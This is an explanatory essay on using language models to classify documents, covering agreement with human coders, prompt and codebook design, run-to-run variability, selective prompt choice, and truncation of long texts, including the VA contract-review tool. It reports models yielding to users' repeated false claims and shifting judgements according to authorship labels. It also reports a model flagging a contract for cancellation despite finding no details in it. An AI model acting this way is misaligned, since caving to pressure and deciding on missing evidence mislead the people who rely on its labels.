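It would be easy to compare the 0.26 with the 0.24 and conclude that the model beat the assessors. But an average of several scores contains less noise than a single score, so anything that tracks quality at all will correlate better with the average. If a scorer has a correlation of ρ with each of k assessors, and the assessors have a correlation of r with each other, the scorer's correlation with their average is approximately

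√k × ρ / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

If three assessors correlate with one another at 0.24, Gemma's correlation of 0.19 with individual assessors corresponds to 0.26 with their average, which matches the reported figure. An additional human assessor would correlate at 0.24 with individuals and 0.34 with the average. Gemma's 0.26 should therefore be compared with 0.34, or its 0.19 with 0.24, and in either comparison it does somewhat worse than the additional assessor would.

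The gap is wider for the panel, but that comparison is less fair to the model. Panel members saw the assessors' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably raised their agreement with each other. Gemma was given neither, and it received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while the assessors could also judge the team, budget and ethics.

These correlations are weak in practical terms. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that someone using Gemma's scores to choose the better of two applications would agree with the assessors' average between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They still see possible uses, such as finding the weakest applications for a quick human check or replacing one of several assessors. The second use is more reasonable because a single assessor's score is also a poor guide to the other assessors' scores.

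In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), Sandström and Thelwall found a similar correlation for the model but a different one between human reviewers, using applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The best correlation between a model and the average expert score was 0.33, again for Gemma 3 27B, when it read only titles and summaries. This was 56% of the correlation between the human reviewers, which must therefore have been about 0.59. The models also agreed with each other (0.34 on average) more than with the experts (0.22), so asking several models may produce a consensus that experts do not share.

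Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested whether a model detects flaws in an application, which a ranking does not show. They took six real computer science proposals from one university and devised 42 changes, each meant to make a proposal worse in one respect. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reviewed the damaged versions, and three other models judged whether each review criticised the planted flaw. Two of those three agreed with a person on all 50 judgements in a sample.

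The reviews caught 21% of the flaws. The rates below combine three ways of running the model and give half credit for partial detection.

| Type of flaw | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | the call's aims no longer match the project | 41% |
| Funding | an inflated budget, or costs without a justification | 33% |
| Timeline | tasks squeezed into an unrealistic period | 21% |
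| Impact | relevant partners replaced with irrelevant ones | 15% |
| Competency | key staff removed | 10% |
| Clarity | unexplained acronyms, vague methods | 6% |

The model never criticised unexplained acronyms. Thorne and colleagues suggest that language models work out unclear terms from context and so do not treat them as faults. This ability helps a model understand a badly written document but makes it worse at judging whether the document is well written.

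These detection rates are a form of sensitivity. The test did not measure specificity, because the judges checked only for the planted flaw. No experts reviewed the damaged proposals, so the rates can't be compared with human performance either. Some of the changes were subtle, and busy assessors might have missed many of them too.

### Whether interpretive criteria explain the difference

Together, these studies suggest that agreement falls as a criterion becomes more interpretive, meaning that the answer depends less on what the text states and more on inference or weighing competing considerations. The studies also differ in other ways that could explain this pattern.

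| Study | Documents | Agreement between people | Best result for a model | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marston and colleagues | synthetic interview answers | alpha 0.94 | alpha 0.92 | leading commercial and open models, April 2026 |
| Haman | synthetic posts of about 80 words | not measured | 99.8% agreement with a jury of models | mostly low-cost models, September 2025 |
| Hila and Hauser | summaries of real court cases | no figure | kappa 0.74 | ChatGPT models from 2025 or earlier |
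| *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* | real applications from 1994 | correlation of about 0.59 | correlation of 0.33 with the average score | medium-sized open models |
| Thelwall and colleagues | two sections of real applications | correlation of 0.24 | correlation of 0.19 with individuals | small and medium-sized open models |
| Thorne and colleagues | real proposals with planted flaws | not measured | 29% of flaws detected | one small open model |

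The best results come from synthetic texts, which were also very short in the test with the highest scores. The worst come from long, real documents and from small or medium-sized open models, which the researchers chose partly because confidential applications could not leave a secure computer. The measures also differ, so an alpha of 0.92 cannot be compared directly with a correlation of 0.19.

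Model size is probably not the main explanation. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, missed almost four in five of the planted flaws in grant proposals, but it did adequately in the humanitarian test, where it matched the coders' label for a refugee's main need on 83% of transcripts (alpha 0.807). Proposal length may account for part of this difference, since the model found 29% of the flaws when it reviewed the proposals in sections, against 17% otherwise.

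Comparisons within a single study give clearer evidence, because the models and the type of document stay the same. In the humanitarian test, the coders disagreed mainly over "inclusivity" and "other", and many models had trouble with the same two categories. Of the 14 configurations the researchers examined closely, six correctly labelled fewer than 80% of the 19 transcripts about discrimination. They tended to name the service the speaker had been refused, such as medical treatment, and miss the reason for the refusal. None of the 14 did consistently well on "other", because they tended to put unusual needs in the nearest named category.

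In the UK grant study, ranking the four calls by how well the assessors agreed with each other (from 0.19 to 0.30) gives the same order as ranking them by how well Gemma agreed with the assessors (from 0.17 to 0.20). Four calls are too few to prove much, but the matching order is consistent with the rule.

Concrete categories are not always easier to classify than interpretive ones. Water, sanitation and hygiene is a very concrete category, yet it caused trouble for at least ten of the 14 configurations in the humanitarian test. Among the court cases, results were far worse for "Health" than for "Energy", although "Health" sounds no more interpretive. Overlap between categories may explain both results. A story about a dangerous walk to the latrines could count as sanitation or as safety. Hila and Hauser found that ChatGPT often confused "Health" with "Labor" and "Environment".

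Models do not always do better where people agree more. The Swedish experts agreed with each other far better than the UK assessors did, but Gemma did about equally well in both countries when given full texts or long sections. Haman cites Goodall and colleagues' study of ethnographic texts, in which models were far from accurate enough even on features that human coders labelled consistently.

An experiment with literary style shows that a strict rule is not enough either. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 ways, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Some participants saw the correct human and AI labels, and others saw them swapped.

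One of the styles was the lipogram, here a text without the letter "e". This criterion is unusually explicit, since anyone can check it by looking for the letter. Queneau's translator never broke the rule, and GPT-4 broke it nine times. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage in 11 of 38 runs. When swapped labels credited that passage to a human, they chose it in 23 of 36. One model praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often with swapped labels (6 of 33) than with correct ones (12 of 31).

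This is an extreme case, because language models are known to be bad at tasks that involve single letters. But the same thing happened more widely in a second experiment, which compared the reasons 14 models gave for their choices before and after the labels were swapped. Arguments about whether the passages followed a formal rule switched to favouring the other passage in 30% of pairs. The figure was 13% for novelty, a much more interpretive criterion, and 9% for clarity.

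These figures measure how easily a label changes a model's judgment, not how accurate the model is. Haverals and Martin suggest that novelty was more stable because Queneau's versions are conspicuously odd. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Still, the results show that models can apply even an objective criterion unreliably. A model can give a confident reason for its judgment without having checked the text against the criterion.

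The evidence better supports the narrower rule that models do well when the text states what the label depends on, the categories do not overlap much, and the prompt includes any conventions that the human coders follow. They do worse when they have to infer something the writer only hints at, notice that something is missing, or combine many considerations into one score. By this rule, models should be better at judging whether a contract supplies nurses to a ward than whether a project is well planned, which people will also disagree about.

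None of these studies tested a model newer than April 2026. The strongest models may since have improved at inference and at finding omissions, and nobody has yet run the large commercial ones on the UK applications. Even with better models, disagreement between human assessors would limit the measured agreement. When two assessors' scores have a correlation of only 0.24, even a perfect judge of proposals would look mediocre when compared with either of them.

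Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot can easily measure how often human readers agree by having two people separately label a few dozen documents under the same written criterion. If they often disagree, the criterion needs revising before any model's score against their labels will mean much. If they nearly always agree, the task is worth trying on a model, but the model's errors still have to be counted.

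## Writing the criterion and the prompt

Clearer rules can make careful readers agree more often. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) examined this using tasks from 14 published political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, separately labelled 100 texts per study, and 13 language models labelled the same texts under the same written rules. Agreement among the three people (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.87 for "negative campaigning" to −0.02, no better than chance, for "emotive rhetoric". All the models except the oldest agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

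One of the low-agreement tasks concerned an adversary's domestic politics. The researchers rewrote its rules with a clearer definition, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases, and everyone relabelled the same texts. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, which may explain some of the gain. The models had no such advantage, but most of the recent ones also agreed better with the people. Two small, older models did worse with the longer rules.

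### Rewriting a vague question

The question "Does this contract relate at all to direct patient care?" has the same flaw as the one Fox asked about the NEH grants. A "yes" would be defensible even for the lawn-mowing contract, because patients may enjoy the garden.

The rewriting starts with what the label is for. An office measuring its spending on outside clinical staff should leave out a contract to maintain infusion pumps, but an office choosing contracts to exempt from a spending freeze should probably include it, because patients depend on the pumps.

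If the office is planning a freeze, it is safer to define the criterion by the services the contract pays for, starting with staff who examine, treat or physically care for patients, than to ask whether patients would suffer without the contract. The second question would require the model to predict consequences that the contract does not state. Replacing "relate at all" with the services-based definition should remove most of the false positives that come from loose associations.

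The definition alone would miss some contracts that the office wants to protect, such as those for maintaining equipment attached to patients or interpreting at appointments. Including these is the office's own convention, so the prompt has to list them, which should reduce false negatives. A list of exclusions, such as cleaning, catering and billing, should reduce false positives among services that happen near patients.

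The prompt should also tell the model to judge a contract by what it pays for rather than by passing mentions. A landscaping contract may promise "a calming environment for patients and nurses", while a staffing contract may list only "RN shifts, Ward 4B". A model that relies on keywords could get both wrong.

A minor service needs a separate rule from a passing mention. A large facilities contract that also supplies one nurse qualifies under an "any service" rule but not under a "main purpose" rule. The office planning a freeze needs the "any service" rule, or it will lose the nurse. Someone sorting research projects by topic would more likely want the "main purpose" rule.

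Examples in the prompt should be borderline cases, ideally in pairs that differ in one respect. For example, repairing infusion pumps meets the criterion, but repairing the pumps in the boiler room does not. An easy example, such as nurses on a ward, probably adds little because the model would classify it correctly anyway.

A yes-or-no question also forces the model to guess when a contract says only "services as described in Annex B" and the annex is missing. An "unclear" label should send many of these cases to a person instead. The model should also give a reason for using the label, because the remedy depends on the reason. If information is missing, somebody has to find it, but if the text is complete and no rule covers it, the office has to add a rule.

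The finished criterion might read as follows.

> Label the contract "yes" if it pays for staff who examine, treat or physically care for patients, for the upkeep of equipment attached to patients, or for interpreters at appointments. One such service is enough, however small its share of the price. Cleaning, catering, building work, billing and staff training do not count. Judge by what the contract pays for, not by whether it mentions patients or nurses. For example, label a contract "yes" if it pays for repairing infusion pumps or interpreting for a deaf patient at an appointment, and "no" if it pays only for repairing boiler-room pumps or translating the hospital's annual report. Label the contract "unclear" if the text does not state what it pays for, or if these rules do not settle the case, and say which of these is the reason. First quote the words that describe the service, then give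 the label.

The quotation comes first so that it can affect the label, and a reviewer can check the quotation against the contract. Nobody has tested this wording, and measuring how often it fails would require a trial on contracts that people have labelled.

### Keeping keywords from deciding the label

Nakamura and colleagues point out that a strict keyword rule, such as counting a keyword, gives the same result every time but usually fails to capture the concept the researcher cares about.

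Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt to avoid this problem in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*. They used GPT-4 to label each education research award from the US National Science Foundation "theoretical", "practical" or "balanced", based on its title and abstract. Words are a poor guide to these labels because practical projects often mention a "framework" and theoretical ones often study classrooms.

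The prompt defined each label and told GPT-4 to classify each project by its primary intellectual purpose. GPT-4 was not to choose "theoretical" merely because an abstract used words such as "framework", "model" or "theory", or "practical" merely because a project studied students, teachers or classrooms. It could choose "balanced" only if the abstract explicitly linked theory and practice. A fourth label, "unclear", was for abstracts with too little information.

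The researchers arrived at these rules by reading GPT-4's mistakes in three pilot rounds.

| Round | Proposals | What the reviewers found | What changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 38 (15.8%) wrongly labelled "balanced" because the abstract mixed both vocabularies | "balanced" now required an explicit link between theory and practice |
| 2 | 320 | this error fell to 6.9%, but GPT-4 labelled some practical projects "theoretical" because they mentioned measurement | the prompt now separated using a method from aiming to develop theory |
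| 3 | 400 | 356 labels (89%) acceptable without revision | the prompt went into use |

Two experts later labelled 600 of the awards without seeing GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 matched the final human label on 87% of them, with a kappa of 0.80. It missed 39 of the 162 awards that the experts called "balanced" and wrongly gave that label to 18 others. In the first pilot, the main problem had been too many "balanced" labels. The stricter rule may have replaced some false positives with false negatives, but the pilots did not measure false negatives.

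GPT-4 answered "unclear" for 394 of 8,642 awards. GPT-4 then processed these a second time, along with 567 labels for which it had reported low confidence, and people reviewed whatever remained unresolved. Only 28 awards turned out to have too little information for any label. GPT-4 therefore usually answered "unclear" when a case was hard but could still be decided from the text.

The prompt asked for a rationale and a supporting phrase only after the label, too late to affect the label, a weakness that would be easy to fix. The sample counts also need some caution, because the listed exclusions leave 8,428 awards but the final sample has 8,715.

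### How much the wording matters

Results are most sensitive to wording when prompts are very short. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten instruction prompts on each of three standard tests. A bare prompt gave the text and a cue such as "Sentiment:", while an instruction prompt stated the task and the permitted labels. The study used Llama models from Meta with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

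Instructions often improved accuracy a great deal. Before any training to follow instructions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69% accuracy on sentiment with bare prompts and 85% with instructions. On multiple-choice questions, its average rose from 44% to 57%, and the standard deviation across the ten prompts fell from 14 points to less than one. But instructions lowered the untuned models' accuracy at sorting news by topic. On sentiment, they also lowered the smallest model's accuracy and more than doubled its variation between prompts.

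The label probabilities help explain this fragility. After a bare prompt, the model often gave each label word a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, because so many other continuations were possible. The label then depends on which of these tiny probabilities is largest, and a small change in wording can easily alter that. Naming the permitted answers in the prompt usually raised the probabilities.

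Adding two labelled examples per category was the most reliable remedy. Adding them to bare prompts raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's average on sentiment from 85% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 4 points to 0.4.

Anyone who types a full question into a chatbot already avoids the worst of this, so the more practical question is how much a detailed codebook adds to a short description. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested this in *Much Ado about Prompting*, using three codebooks that economists had written for human coders. One defined what counts as a promise in messages between players of an economic game. The other two defined levels of strategic thinking, meaning how many steps ahead a player reasons about what others will do.

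The table shows how often GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, matched the human label. The figures for one-line descriptions with examples are the starting scores plus the reported gains.

| Prompt | Promises | Strategic thinking, voting game | Strategic thinking, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line description of the labels | 73% | 47% | 50% |
| Full rules and background | 74% | 81% | 81% |
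| One-line description with worked examples | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Full rules, background and worked examples | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Full rules helped most when the concept was technical. They hardly helped with promises, probably because the model already had a workable definition of a promise. But the 21 worked examples in the promise codebook raised agreement considerably, which suggests that the coders' definition differed from the ordinary one in ways that examples convey better than rules.

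Çelebi and Penczynski summarise their result as 82–88% agreement across four models, but only GPT 5.4 stayed within that range on all three tasks. With full rules and examples, the four models' agreement ranged from 68% to 88%. These figures cover only the messages that both human coders had labelled the same way. The coders' initial agreement on promises was low (alpha of 0.48), so the test left out many hard cases.

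More information sometimes made results worse. Adding the full rules without examples lowered the larger Qwen model's score on promises from 70.5% to 66.2%. In the voting game, the two smaller models did best with detailed label definitions and little or no background about the experiment. Even irrelevant text did not noticeably affect GPT 5.4. At least with smaller models, it is probably best to leave out background that does not help decide the label.

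Once the prompt contained the full rules, their presentation mattered little. Changing the layout had almost no significant effect on any of the four models. Telling the model to act as an expert, which is common advice, never had a significant effect on its own. Translating the rules into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one percentage point when the prompt had no examples.

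Turning on GPT 5.4's reasoning mode did not make up for missing rules either. With only a one-line description, it lowered the model's agreement on the voting game from 47% to about 36%, and with the full rules it made no significant difference. But in the humanitarian test, reasoning clearly improved Claude's labels under a full codebook, so reasoning is worth testing for each model and task.

Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that these results come from favourable conditions. The messages were about games with fixed rules and used a narrow vocabulary, and the codebooks were unusually precise. Wording may matter more for contracts or syllabuses, especially when the codebook gives little detail.

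In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) had six models label 198 conversations by whether a chatbot had held its position or given in to the user. The models' agreement with Parikh's own labels, measured by kappa, was 0.68 to 0.81 with rules written before the project's codebook and 0.84 to 0.91 with the codebook. Parikh credits the codebook for the improvement, which is reasonable because the models and conversations were the same. But Parikh wrote both the codebook and the reference labels, so the improvement shows that the codebook conveyed one person's judgement well, not that other people would make the same judgement.

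Parikh also tried and rejected another revision of the codebook, which increased agreement among the models but did not bring them closer to any of the human coders who had labelled the conversations independently. Someone who revises a criterion until several models agree could easily mistake the same change for an improvement.

### Rewording and rerunning

In September 2025 the Texas A&M University System was preparing to audit courses at its 12 universities after a controversy over a lesson on gender identity. Emails obtained by The Texas Tribune show that Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, asked an AI tool how many courses at one university discussed feminism. Each time she phrased the question slightly differently, she got a different number. She told colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or "we need to fine tune our requests".

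The published account gives neither the wordings nor the numbers, so several explanations are possible. Castillo may have changed the criterion without meaning to. "Courses about feminism" and "courses that mention feminism" should produce different counts even from a perfect reader, because a literature course with one week on Virginia Woolf might meet only the second criterion. If she asked everything in one conversation, her earlier questions and the tool's answers would have been part of each new prompt. The tool might also have given different numbers for the same question, but there is no report that anyone tested this.

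A single question about a whole catalogue also makes errors hard to trace, because the model has to find the relevant courses, judge them and count them in one answer. It is better to have the model label each course separately and then count the labels in a spreadsheet. Anyone can then see which courses' labels changed between two attempts.

The same prompt can produce different labels on different runs, and turning off random sampling does not completely prevent this. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two labels are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model chooses. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies that ran identical prompts 30 to 50 times and found that 8–12% of labels changed across runs. Elsewhere they give a range of 2–12%, depending on the model and task.

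Running the original prompt twice and then the reworded one helps separate the effect of the wording from the variation between runs. Suppose 40 of 1,000 labels differ between the two runs of the original prompt. If the reworded prompt changes 45 labels, the wording probably had little effect, but if it changes 150, the wording matters. Comparing only the total number of flagged courses can hide these changes, because 20 courses may gain a flag while another 20 lose one.

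With reference labels, the same comparison can show whether a new prompt is more accurate. Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test, which considers only the documents that one prompt labels correctly and the other does not. If b documents are right only under the new prompt and c only under the old one, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose the new prompt corrects 60 labels out of 1,000 and makes 40 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by two percentage points and the statistic is 20² / 100 = 4. If the prompts were equally accurate, chance would produce a value at least that large about 5% of the time. That is weak evidence that the new prompt is better, especially for someone who has already tried ten prompts. Çelebi and Penczynski required a probability below 0.1%, which corresponds to a statistic of about 10.8.

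A Texas A&M spokesman told The Texas Tribune that staff were testing whether prompts gave repeatable results, and that people would make any decisions about courses. Repeatability is worth testing, but a prompt that doesn't distinguish between mentioning a topic and being about it can produce the same wrong answer every time.

### Leading questions

A prompt can also push the model towards one answer. Administrators at Texas State University gave faculty a prompt for revising course descriptions. According to The Texas Tribune, it told a chatbot to "identify any language that signals advocacy", among other things, and to write three versions without that language. This wording implies that the description contains such language. A neutral prompt would define advocacy, ask whether the description contains any, and offer "none" as an ordinary answer.

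Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the authorship labels on a passage changed the models' judgements of it. The prompt should therefore leave out who submitted a document, and what the user expects or hopes to find, unless the criterion depends on that information.

Users can also pressure a model after its first answer. Chris Gilliard, co-director of the Critical Internet Studies Institute, told the Tribune that people can often "goad" chatbots into the answer they want by correcting them. Parikh tested 60 models in scripted conversations where the user repeated a demand over four messages, for instance insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. The models gave up the position they should have kept in 22% of conversations in one set of scenarios and 34% in another. Newer models gave in less often.

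None of these conversations involved classifying documents, and the pressure in them was much stronger than that of a slightly leading question, so the percentages do not apply here. Still, arguing with a chatbot about a label is a bad way to correct the label. If the label looks wrong, the user should change the criterion and rerun it on every document, each in a new conversation. Otherwise the documents whose labels the user disliked will have been judged by a different test from the rest.

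### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

Someone can mislead others without changing any labels by hand if they try many prompts and keep the one with the most convenient result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how easy this is in social science. They use "LLM hacking" for any case in which the choice of model, prompt or settings leads a researcher to a false conclusion, by accident or on purpose.

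The researchers used 18 models and several versions of the prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

For each hypothesis, the researchers first ran a statistical test on the human labels. They counted a difference as real if its p-value was 0.05 or lower, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance no more than 5% of the time if the groups were the same. They then repeated the test with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A combination failed if it led to a different conclusion than the human labels did.

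For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference by this standard, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination made the difference disappear, and for 68.3%, at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

The 94.4% is how often someone who tried every combination could find a false result, not the chance that an honest researcher gets one. Such a search can often succeed even when each combination has a low error rate. If 50 combinations each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Real combinations are not independent, because they label the same texts and share some errors, but many also have error rates above 5%.

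Two features of the design probably raise the figure. The search could use the weakest of the 18 models, including some with only about a billion parameters. Also, a p-value above 0.05 on the human labels does not prove there is no difference. If the human labels gave 0.06 and a model's labels gave 0.04, the result would count as a false positive, although the evidence had barely changed.

The risk for honest researchers was lower but still serious. A single plausible combination led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models tested and for about half with the smallest. When the p-value was close to 0.05, error rates approached 70%. Prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in these errors, compared with 21% for the type of task. No style of prompt was reliably safer, but a small rewording could still reverse a close result, so this finding is consistent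 with the 94.4%.

How much people agreed on a task's labels did not predict how often the models' labels led to false conclusions. A clear criterion is therefore not enough for comparing groups, because even a few errors can create a false difference if they fall mostly in one group. If a model tends to miss clinical services in contracts from small clinics, those clinics will appear to buy less care than they do.

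Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. This makes deliberate selection harder but doesn't prevent accidental errors, which human labels did most to reduce. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

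People are also sensitive to changes in instructions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, made the same changes to the instructions for human annotators and models. Both groups' labels shifted, particularly when the researchers used a different set of labels or changed the label format. Nakamura and colleagues report that most models were more sensitive to small prompt changes on texts that human coders had also disagreed on. Some apparent model faults therefore come from ambiguity in the document or the criterion, which hiring people would not remove.

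In Li and colleagues' experiment, typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected the models more than the people, although neither changes the question. Çelebi and Penczynski's results suggest that a strong model with a full codebook is much less sensitive to such details, but their study did not test the same changes. Models also make it far easier to try different wordings until one gives a convenient answer. Asking a team of coders to relabel 10,000 documents under 50 wordings would be slow, expensive and hard to hide, but one person with a chatbot subscription could do it in private and report only the last attempt.

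## Giving the model a long document

Even a well-written criterion cannot help if the model never receives the passage that decides the case. Many of the texts in the tests so far were a few paragraphs long at most, but a contract or grant file can run to hundreds of pages. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word each.

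There are three main ways to handle a long document. The user can supply all of it if it fits in the window, or supply only the opening, which is called truncation. The third way is chunking, which means splitting the document into pieces, labelling each piece and combining the labels. (Some people supply a summary instead, which brings problems of its own.)

### Where the evidence lies

A single passage can settle whether a document meets some criteria. If a clause on page 140 of a hospital contract provides interpreters at appointments, the contract meets the "any service" rule for patient care. The other pages can't change that, so the method only has to get that clause to the model.

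Other criteria depend on the whole document. The model has to compare all the services in a contract and their prices to decide whether patient care is its main purpose. It may have to compare a timetable on page 5 with a staff list on page 30 to decide whether a research plan is feasible. A definition can also change the meaning of a clause many pages away. A clause that supplies "Personnel" to a ward looks like patient care until one reads on page 2 that "Personnel" means office staff.

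A criterion can also depend on something being absent, such as a termination clause. Searching every chunk can prove that a contract lacks one, which no single passage can do.

| What settles the criterion | Whole document | Opening only | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | works if the model finds the passage | misses anything later | works, but false positives accumulate |
| Proportions, or passages far apart | the best choice if it fits | works only if the opening states the answer | each label ignores the other chunks |
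| The absence of something | works if the model overlooks nothing | cannot establish it | works if the model searches every chunk |

### When the opening is enough

Truncating a document does little harm when its opening reliably contains the answer. In *Beyond Token Limits*, Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) sorted speeches, news reports and laws into the policy topics of the Comparative Agendas Project, whose labels Hila and Hauser also used. They trained Longformer, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens, on texts cut off at 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The cut-off made no significant difference to its results on long texts, probably because a speech or bill usually reveals its topic early.

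"Long" here meant 512 tokens or more, and about 83% of the texts had fewer than 2,048, so even the shortest cut-off kept at least a quarter of most documents. The experiment provides little evidence about a 200-page bill, or about a criterion that depends on a single clause near the end.

Truncation did more damage in a test of search models. *ItColBERT* (2026) used a collection of Italian documents so long that models limited to the first 512 tokens processed only 20.2% of the text. Splitting the documents into chunks raised the share of relevant documents among the top 100 results from 68.5% to 75.5%, with no retraining. Search is a different task from classification, but a classifier can't use text that has been cut off either.

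### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. DOGE, the office that cancelled the humanities grants, had a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to US military veterans. He had no experience in government or health care. ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained his code, reported that he started on 17 March and wrote the first version of a contract-review tool the next day, partly with AI.

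The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that could be cancelled. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, but it would be nearer 1,700 at a typical six characters per word, including the space.

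The central instruction was to spare "direct patient care". The prompt gave some examples of such care, but it did not define "core medical/benefits" or "necessary consultant". It also left the model to decide which equipment was "critical" and which prices were reasonable. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

One of these contracts paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients. The model recorded every detail of the contract as "not found" but still flagged it for cancellation, on the grounds that there was no evidence of "direct clinical support". The opening probably contained little about the service, though a failure to extract the text from the file could also explain the result. Either way, the tool treated missing evidence as a reason to cancel, when an "unclear" label would have sent the contract to a person.

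Truncation may also have caused false negatives. The prompt included an instruction to flag contracts related to DEI, but the model flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information rarely appears in the first few pages. There may also have been few such contracts.

More text would not have fixed every error. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It described the contract correctly and applied the criterion reasonably, but the criterion was bad because hospitals cannot work without internet access.

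The model also got contract values wrong. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it picked out an irrelevant number, and sometimes it used an outdated version of the contract. Public databases already held the correct values, so a language model wasn't needed to find them.

The prompt also included corrections for past mistakes, but ProPublica found that they all concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Corrections in only one direction tend to raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

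Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. Experts noted that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. An older model could plausibly have limited how much text he could send in a single prompt. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has a window of 4,096 tokens, and 10,000 characters take up roughly 2,500 of them before the instructions are added. But his code could have sent the rest of each contract in further prompts.

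He also said that the VA terminated no contract "without human review". He gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and told ProPublica he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. By June 2025 ProPublica had identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. This does not show whether the flags caused the cancellations.

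The VA's inspector general later reviewed 2,210 contract actions from the wider cost-cutting effort. The VA had terminated 435 of them, terminated and then reinstated another 100, and never terminated the other 1,675, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). Many proposed cancellations therefore did not go ahead, which fits Lavingia's account. But the review's figures cannot be used to calculate how many of his tool's flags were correct, because it also covered requests made before he arrived. One of those, in February, gave staff less than 11 hours to check 1,049 contract actions.

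The inspector general also found that the VA had given Congress greatly inflated contract values. VA officials blamed a faulty dashboard and staff unfamiliar with contracting terms, so this error is separate from the model's $34 million figures.

### Whether length itself causes errors

Supplying the whole contract would have avoided the truncation, but a model can do worse simply because its input is long. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from the more familiar problem of failing to find the relevant passage. They inserted irrelevant essays between the information and the question in short maths, multiple-choice knowledge and coding problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word.

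Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems extended to 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy on those problems was still 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, and even when they blocked the model from using the filler at all, which left the distance between the information and the question as the only difference. Distraction therefore cannot fully explain the drop. They suspect that training leaves models less able to work across such distances.

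Performance fell less in larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 percentage points depending on the task, while Gemini 2.0 ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 6.2. The researchers did not test whether these models could recite the information, because the models sometimes refused. The Claude results are hard to use because the rows for two unrelated tasks contain identical numbers, which suggests a copying error.

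Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured a larger loss over greater lengths. Software generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers were known without human labelling. Of the 35 open-weight models in the study, 26 answered questions about both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. The median loss between those lengths was 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 24.8% to 28.6%, though at scores that low the gain is probably noise. The other 25 models lost between 3.2 and 28.3 points.

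Eleven models were also tested at 200,000 tokens, where they scored 23.9 points lower on average than at 32,000. The drop was hard to predict from results at shorter lengths. GLM 4.6 scored 93% at 32,000 tokens and 86% at 128,000, but only 38% at 200,000, where Qwen3 Next 80B still scored 83%. A model's advertised context window is therefore a poor guide to how much text it can use well.

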